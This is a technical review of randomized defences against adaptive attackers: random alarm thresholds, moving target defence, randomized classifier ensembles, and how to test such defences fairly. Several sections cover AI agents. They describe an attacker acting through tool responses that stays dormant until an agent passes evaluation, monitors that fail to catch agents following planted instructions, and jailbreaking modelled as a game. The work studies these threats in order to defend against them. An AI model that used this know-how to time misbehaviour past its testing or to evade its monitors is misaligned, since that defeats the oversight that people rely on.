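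The proposed remedy keeps the same coverage probabilities and spreads the choice over as many schedules as possible by picking the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. In simulations of a simpler game with one observed target, this did nearly as well as a policy designed for the exact leak, and did better when the defender was wrong about which target was leaking.

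Xu and colleagues prove that some correlation is unavoidable when the number of guards is fixed, because posting a guard in one place leaves fewer for the others. A detector that makes a new random draw for every input avoids the problem, unless analysts can check only a limited number of alarms.

Response times can also reveal which configuration was drawn. In *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026) study systems that switch between configurations so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date. They rotated a small cloud service among four versions of Python. One version took about 2.52 milliseconds on average to respond, and the others took 2.14 to 2.20. Single responses varied by more than a millisecond, but by averaging over 500 requests, an attacker in the same cloud region could tell when the slow version was running, which left only three versions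 that looked alike.

Adding random delays doesn't solve this, because the attacker can average them away too. The attacker is limited by how many measurements they can make before the next switch. If single responses vary by 1.3 milliseconds, the attacker needs about 170 of them to estimate the average to within 0.1 millisecond. Collecting that many takes 17 seconds at ten requests per second, so a daily switch would be far too slow.

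A detector that runs extra checks only when it has drawn a strict threshold could leak its draw in the same way. It would be safer to compute the same score every time and apply the random threshold at the end.

Changing the configuration often is more useful when the attacker needs a lot of data to learn each one. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, simulated an attacker who falsifies measurements from a power grid so that they still fit the laws of electricity. The operator can expose such attacks by slightly changing the electrical properties of some lines, which makes the attacker's model of the grid wrong.

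Xiao and Weng's method generates five good sets of changes for each situation. In their simulation, the attacker trained a neural network on past measurements to produce false ones that would pass the operator's checks. The detection rate fell as the attacker gathered more data, and fell fastest under a conventional method that tends to choose similar changes in similar conditions. Picking at random from the five candidates kept detection highest. They have yet to test this against an attacker who recognizes repeated configurations.

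### Attacks spread thinly over time

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an evaluator who tests an AI system for a limited time and then approves it. An attacker with access to the system, for example through the tool responses it receives, does nothing until the approval. Until then, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so no test during that period can detect the attacker, even if the evaluator makes secret random choices.

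Singh tried this on banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. After approval, the attacker caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none in 191 matched runs without the attack.

Keeping the approval secret helps only partly. In another test, a language model controlled the attack and saw only a hint before each task about whether testing was still under way. The hint was correct 80% of the time. On average, the model estimated a 7% chance that testing had ended while it was still under way, and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random.

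The defender therefore has to keep watching after approval. Singh proposes a monitor that counts harmful events and calculates how much better a raised rate explains the record than the normal rate does. Because the attacker's rate is unknown, the monitor averages this comparison over many possible rates and shuts the system down when the average reaches a set level. Singh calls it a "mixture" monitor because of this averaging; it makes no random draws. The defender can make the monitor public, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the current value.

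Let *p* be the highest normal rate of events, *T* the number of inputs, and *α* the permitted chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The number of events above the normal rate is then at most

√(½*T* × (ln(*T*/*α*) + (1 − *p*)/(4*p*))) + 1.

Suppose the defender counts each input at level 3 or 4 as an event. Such inputs make up 15% of normal inputs in the four-level example. With *α* = 5%, an account can produce at most about 76 events beyond the normal 15% over 1,000 inputs, and 262 over 10,000. Ten times as many inputs allow only about 3.4 times as many extra events.

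A monitor designed for one attack rate lacks this protection, so an attacker who stays slightly above the normal rate can keep adding events in proportion to the number of inputs. Singh calculated the worst case over 100 attempts for two simulated robot tasks. The mixture monitor allowed about 14 extra events in each task, while the single-rate monitor allowed 35 in one and 24 in the other.

In live tests of up to 24 tasks each, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value. Violations fell from 12.0 per run without a monitor to 3.8 with the mixture monitor and 4.7 with the single-rate monitor. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from stopping early, as the mixture monitor ended runs after about 12 tasks on average. Among the tasks that ran, the share with a violation also fell, from 50% to about 31%.

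A random policy with *H* = 6 keeps the attacker's expected total very low, but raises about 200 false alarms per 1,000 normal inputs. The mixture monitor has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarms in the same period, but it allows dozens of extra high-value inputs and does not respond to attacks at levels 1 and 2. It also gives each account its own allowance, so an attacker with 100 accounts can do up to 100 times as much harm. Singh's guarantee also assumes that the defender sees every harmful event and can shut the attacker out permanently.

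### Holding the defender to the policy

A defender who runs a random policy for months will be tempted to stop randomizing. Braverman and Garg illustrate this with applicants at two levels. Half start at level 2 and are qualified, and the other half start at level 1 and are not. Moving up from level 1 costs half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because if it accepts only level 2, everyone at level 1 moves up. Accepting level 2 always and level 1 half the time removes the reason to move, and 75% of decisions are then correct.

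Once everyone has stayed put, though, the decision-maker can see who is qualified and could get every decision right by rejecting level 1. If applicants expect that, they all move up and accuracy falls back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove, under their assumptions about the cost of moving, that with every random rule that beats the best fixed one, the decision-maker would do better by breaking the promise once people have responded to the rule.

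The defender faces a similar temptation in the four-level example. If every attacker chooses level 2, all the alarms at levels 3 and 4 are false. Switching them off would lower the expected loss from 0.2525 to 0.2 per input, but the loss would rise to 0.4 once attackers noticed and moved to level 4. The average loss would fall only if attackers took so long to notice that the defender had the lower loss about three quarters of the time. An attacker can check with only a few attempts, because seven level 4 attacks in a row would all get through less than 1% of the time under the announced policy.

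The value of commitment depends on the payoffs. In the four-level example, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, and the Nash equilibrium without commitment gives the same expected loss of 0.2525. But in the inspection game, commitment removed most of the inspector's loss.

Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the available information, since it is easier to withhold information from decision-makers than to make them ignore it. In one of their examples, a fixed rule based on noisy features is more accurate than any fixed rule based on exact ones. A defender could similarly give the alarm system a deliberately blurred score and no access to the original.

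Another option is to make the draws auditable:

1. Before each period, the defender publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret key. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the key, but nobody can later substitute a different one.
2. Each input receives a serial number on arrival, and the key and serial number together determine its random draw.
3. After the period, the defender gives the key to an auditor, who checks it against the fingerprint and recomputes every draw.

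The auditor would find out if the defender skipped an inconvenient alarm or spared a favoured customer. A count of alarms alone would reveal only a change in the overall alarm rate. For example, if the detector should flag half of 1,000 inputs at level 4, a total of 450 is suspicious, but it doesn't show who received special treatment.

The audit works only if the records are complete and the defender can't choose which serial number an input receives. Anyone who steals the key can predict every draw until the key changes, so the defender should change it often. The auditor also needs to see what happened after each alarm, because a defender can follow every draw and still save money by not investigating.

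Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require identical applicants to receive identical decisions. Drawing by serial number violates that requirement. A secret key applied to the features alone would satisfy it, but attackers could then learn which inputs get through.

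## Testing the policy against disguised inputs

A gain cap holds only if the score reflects what each attack is worth. Using a score leaves the defender fewer alarm rules to consider, but attackers can still send any input, including valuable attacks with low scores. For example, someone sending infected PDF files can often add harmless content until a file looks ordinary, without disabling the malicious code.

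### What a disguise does to the gain cap

Let *a*(*s*) be the alarm probability at score *s*, and let *M*(*s*) be the value of the best attack that an attacker can disguise to have that score. Suppose again that an attack is worth nothing if it raises an alarm. All inputs with the same score run the same risk, so an attacker who aims for score *s* will send the most valuable one. The attacker then picks the best score:

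best gain = maximum over all *s* of *M*(*s*) × (1 − *a*(*s*)).

In the four-level example, the defender assumed that an attack with a score of 2 was worth 2, and so never flagged that score. If an attacker can disguise an attack worth 4 so that it scores 2, it always gets through. The cap on the attacker's gain then rises from 2 to 4, which is what the attacker would gain with no detector.

A defender who knows *M*(*s*) can allow for disguises by replacing the level in the formula with *M*(*s*), so that *a*(*s*) = 1 − *G*/*M*(*s*), and then choosing the cap again. The table gives the defender's expected loss per input when attackers can lower any attack's score by up to a given number of levels.

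| Levels by which attackers can lower the score | Attacker's best gain, original policy | Loss, original policy | Loss, refitted policy | Loss, best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3525 | 0.334 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4525 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4525 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

If attackers can lower the score by two levels, the original policy is worse than never raising an alarm, which gives a loss of 0.400. Refitting the policy helps, but the advantage of randomizing over the best fixed rule falls from 25% without disguises to 17% with one level and under 3% with two. With three levels, an attack worth 4 could have any score, so the defender does best by switching the detector off.

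### Searching for the best disguise

To find *M*(*s*), the defender has to search all the inputs with score *s* for the most valuable attack. If there are 30 yes-or-no features and the score counts the suspicious answers, about 155 million inputs have a score of 15. The defender needed only a handful of numbers to choose the policy, but checking it requires searching the full input space, which doubles in size with every added feature.

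Random sampling is a weak substitute for a full search. Petrova and colleagues tried 30,000 random inputs when they looked for the best attack on their DNS detector. If one low-scoring input in a million were a top-value attack, a search of that size would have a 3% chance of finding it, so a failed search is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Any attack that the tester does find shows that attackers can gain at least that much, so incomplete testing can make a policy look safer than it is but not more dangerous.

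The search is easier if the score has a simple structure. When the value and the score are both sums over the features, finding the best disguise is a *knapsack problem*, which means choosing the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Standard methods solve this quickly if the weights are small whole numbers. No comparable shortcut exists for a neural network's score.

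Thresholds on one score are also easier to test than a mixture of unrelated classifiers. Ten thresholds give only eleven cases to check, because an input that passes one threshold also passes every laxer one. Ten unrelated classifiers can give up to 1,024 combinations of results, and the best attack could produce any of them. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, proved that finding the best attack on a random choice among linear classifiers is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow with the number of features. For a fixed number of classifiers, the time needed grows only as a power of the number of features. They also warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. Later work on images showed that a test that uses such an attack can greatly overstate how well a defence works.

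### Choosing a classifier at random

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) randomized the classifier itself in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defender draws the weights of a linear classifier from one probability distribution, and the attacker draws the changes to each attack from another. The method searches for a Nash equilibrium between the two distributions.

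The researchers tested their classifier on handwritten digits (784 pixel values), emails (1,000 words, each present or absent) and PDF files (114 keywords). In each test, they set the false-alarm rate to 1% and measured how the detection rate fell as a simulated attacker made larger changes. On emails and PDF files, the detection rate fell less with their classifier than with a standard one or an earlier game-theoretic method without randomness. On PDF files, their classifier caught slightly fewer attacks when the attacker changed nothing.

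The randomness may have contributed little to this result. InvarSVM, a fixed classifier designed for worst-case changes, also held up well on emails and PDF files. On the emails, both methods spread their weights more evenly over the words, so the attacker had to change more words. The simulated attacker knew the weights of the classifier under attack, so the test did not measure the benefit of secrecy. Rota Bulò and colleagues did not settle how much of the improvement came from the probability distributions.

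Pinot and colleagues had proved that some random mixture beats any fixed classifier when changes carry a penalty, and they also built such a mixture for images. They trained the first classifier on images altered to fool it, a method called *adversarial training*. They trained the second on images that fooled the first, and used the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, it classified 40% correctly, compared with 26%. The mixture's accuracy on unaltered images was two or three percentage points lower than the single classifier's.

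The attacker in these tests knew both classifiers and how often the defender used each. But the attack maximized the average *loss*, a smooth measure of how wrong a classifier is, when it should have maximized the average number of mistakes. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the two goals can lead to different attacks.

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between two classifiers. The attacker can move the input 1.2 units in total, and fools the first classifier by moving it at least 1 unit east and the second by moving it at least 1 unit north. Moving east fools the first classifier, so the attack works half the time. Moving diagonally takes the input only 0.85 units in each direction and fools neither. Yet with logistic loss, the diagonal move has the higher average loss, 0.62 against 0.56. An attack that maximizes average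 loss therefore moves the input diagonally and fails, and the tester wrongly concludes that the randomized defense is robust.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works through the mixture's classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It adjusts the image to fool each classifier and keeps the change only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. They rebuilt the mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and tested them on four image datasets.

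| Images | Single classifier | Mixture, attack on average loss | Mixture, attack on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every case, the mixture looked much better than the single classifier under the old attack but was worse under the new one. In tests that varied how often the defender used each classifier, using only the first was always best. The old attack had already shown signs of a problem. Giving it ten random starting points made the mixture look slightly more robust, at 63.0% instead of 61.1%, although a more thorough search should never weaken an attack that has the right objective.

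A short calculation would also have ruled out the 61.1% figure. The defender used the first classifier about 90% of the time, and attackers could always fool the second. On the 54.3% of images where attackers could also fool the first, the mixture was right at most about 10% of the time. On the other 45.7%, attackers could fool only the second, so the mixture was right about 90% of the time. Overall accuracy was therefore at most about 47%.

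A mixture can help only on inputs where attackers can fool either classifier but not both at once, called matching penny configurations. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved that a mixture of two classifiers helps only if the share of such inputs exceeds the difference between the classifiers' error rates under attack. For the CIFAR-10 pair, that difference is 45.7 percentage points. A larger share is unlikely because changes that fool one image classifier often fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag also proposed a new way to train mixtures. The resulting mixtures are about as robust as adversarially trained classifiers or a combined vote of several classifiers. Their main advantage is that they need less computation, since only one small classifier has to run on each image.

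Training classifiers to differ from each other does not solve the problem either. In the 2022 tests, each of three such classifiers withstood about 87% of the attacks aimed at the other two, but none of the attacks aimed at itself. A random choice among the three would be right about 58% of the time if attackers could do no better than target one of them, but it was right 14.9% of the time against the new attack.

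### Changing the input at random

Other defences keep one classifier and randomly alter each image before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined a defence that slightly enlarges an image by a random amount and adds a random border. The strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% of images correctly classified. They had dismissed as "computationally impossible" a stronger attack that averages over the random draws at each step, but that attack defeated the defence.

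In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that even the averaging was unnecessary. They attacked this defence and four others using only one random draw per step, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. For the random enlargement, 200 steps were enough, whereas the earlier evaluation had used 30,000 calculations of how to change the image. Each step meets a new draw, so the randomness largely averages out over many small steps. Averaging within each step helped only when the defence was more random. With heavy noise, 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each.

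Adding more randomness to the images makes the classifier err more often, so the defender retrains it to cope with the alterations. Once the classifier has learned to ignore them, it behaves much as it would without them, and most of the protection disappears.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the class from the feature's sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1. The table gives the results for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift the feature by 0.5.

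| | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column is the measure that Gao and colleagues use for robustness. The noise improves it only because the classifier now gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before anyone attacks them. The share of correct answers under attack falls. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy, and the apparent robustness disappears.

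The same thing happened with real images. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that chains several random transformations. After they retrained the classifier to handle these transformations, attacks succeeded nearly every time. They expect random changes to help mainly against attackers who know little about the defence and can make few attempts. In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report no evidence of protection against attackers with full knowledge. The exception is randomized smoothing, which remains useful for proving that small changes cannot alter a particular decision.

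If the noise is meant to produce a stable vote, the defender doesn't need fresh randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes a set of draws in advance and takes a majority vote over them. This fixed classifier does nearly as well under attack as the randomized one, and the number of draws it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

As in the tests by Lucas and colleagues, unsuccessful attacks carried no penalty and every mistake counted equally, so these failures are not evidence against a random threshold meant to deter large attacks. But they do show that a weak test can easily make a random defence look strong.

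### What tests in 2026 found

Recent results mostly agree with the older ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that shop online by looking at images of web pages. Adding random noise to the images kept accuracy at 39.6% against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Accuracy fell to 12.1% against an attacker who knew about it and averaged over two noise draws at each step. With JPEG compression, which is not random, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. The margins of error for 12.1% and 8.3% overlap, so these results don't clearly show that the randomness helped.

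*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a random defence for detectors of faked voice recordings. The defence uses a diffusion model to clean suspicious recordings. Under an attack that averaged over the random draws, the defence's combined error on clean and attacked recordings was 14.2% for one of the detectors tested, compared with 15.8% for the best simple transformation.

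That attack used an approximation, however, because calculating exactly how each change to a recording affects the cleaned version takes too much computation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that random cleaning defences are especially vulnerable when attackers do this calculation accurately, which is difficult mainly because of the memory it needs. A defence can therefore look robust partly because attacking it properly takes too much memory or computation. The audio test also left out another defence because each evaluation would have needed three passes through a diffusion model.

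In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) tested a randomized defense with and without its randomness. They trained ten classifiers on different sets of features and used a random third of them for each decision. Attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 100% against the original single classifier. Without the random choice, they succeeded 35.6% of the time, so randomness accounted for only about three points of the 67-point drop. It had a larger effect on the attacker's workload, raising the share of cases that took more attempts than attacking the original classifier did from 65.5% to 78.1%. The data were 600 artificial points with ten features. The attack was a standard method for finding a classifier's boundary, and one designed for the random version might do better.

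### How to run a fair test

For an alarm policy, the tester is looking for the attacker's best expected gain. The image tests suggest the following procedure.

1. Give the tester the score, the alarm probabilities and the software, but not the results of the draws.
2. Count only disguised attacks that still work. In their PDF test, Rota Bulò and colleagues let the attacker add keywords but not remove any, because removing them might break the malicious code.
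3. Search for the input with the highest average gain over the draw. If the search has to use a smoother measure, compare its best candidates by their actual average gain.
4. Try the best attack on each fixed rule in the mixture as well. If one of these does better than the main search, the search has failed.
5. Repeat the search with more effort and different starting points. If the best gain is still rising, the true value is probably higher.
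6. Report the highest gain beside the policy's false-alarm rate, and do the same for the best fixed rule.

When the policy applies a random threshold to a score, the third step needs no sampling. The tester computes a candidate attack's score, looks up the probability of an alarm at that score, and calculates the attack's expected gain exactly. The tester can then put all the effort into finding better disguises.

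When the tester can only run the detector and count alarms, luck can make an attack look better than it is. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 candidate attacks ten times each, and each has a 50% chance of getting through on any try. On average, about one will get through all ten times and look like a perfect attack. The tester should therefore choose the best candidate on one set of runs and measure its gain on fresh ones.

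Reporting the false-alarm rate beside the gain prevents a policy from looking good simply because it raises many alarms. In the four-level example, the original policy has a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. A test without disguises would show a gain of 2 for this policy, and a test that found the two-level disguise would show a gain of 4. The refitted policy has a gain of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

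### Monitors for language models

Tests of language-model monitors often report how well a score ranks inputs, usually as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. A monitor can do well on this measure and still be useless as an alarm. In Gao's tests on agents facing planted instructions, one monitor ranked 92% of such pairs correctly. But when its threshold was set to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

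The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the tester counts checks or tasks. An agent may take many steps to complete a task, and the monitor may check each one. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, Gao calculates that 40% of safe tasks with ten checks will raise at least one false alarm, as will 64% of those with twenty. To keep the rate at 5% per task with ten checks, the defender has to lower the rate per check to about 0.5%.

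Random thresholds make this worse. The steps of one task often have similar scores, so with a fixed threshold they tend to raise alarms together, and the false-alarm rate per task stays closer to the rate per check. If the defender draws a new threshold at every step, the alarms are independent even when all the scores are the same. Drawing one threshold per task would avoid the extra false alarms, but an attacker who passed the first check could then safely repeat the same attack for the rest of the task.

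Neither Gao nor Tehabsim and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the monitor. Such attackers are likely to do better, as they did against the shopping agents. Singh's monitor held up against an informed attacker, but it counted harmful events after they happened, so the attacker could not escape it by disguising an input.

The search for disguises is even larger for text than for images. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model jailbreaking as a game in which the defender commits to a response and the attacker replies. They consider the game over all possible prompts impossible to compute, so their defender, which does not randomize, explores a sample of the conversations an attacker might try and blocks the dangerous ones in advance.

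They call a prompt's surroundings fragile if the defender blocks the prompt but many similar prompts would succeed. They measure this by the average success rate of these variants, but the attacker's best gain depends on the most successful one. If 1% of the variants work every time, the average can still be low, but an attacker who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. A tester should therefore report the best variant found as well as the average.

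The main evidence for random thresholds comes from models and recorded data. Lisý and colleagues, Roussillon and Loiseau, and Petrova and colleagues did not run one in live service against real attackers. The airport system ARMOR has been in live service, but it randomizes where and when police carry out checks, not the score at which a detector raises an alarm.
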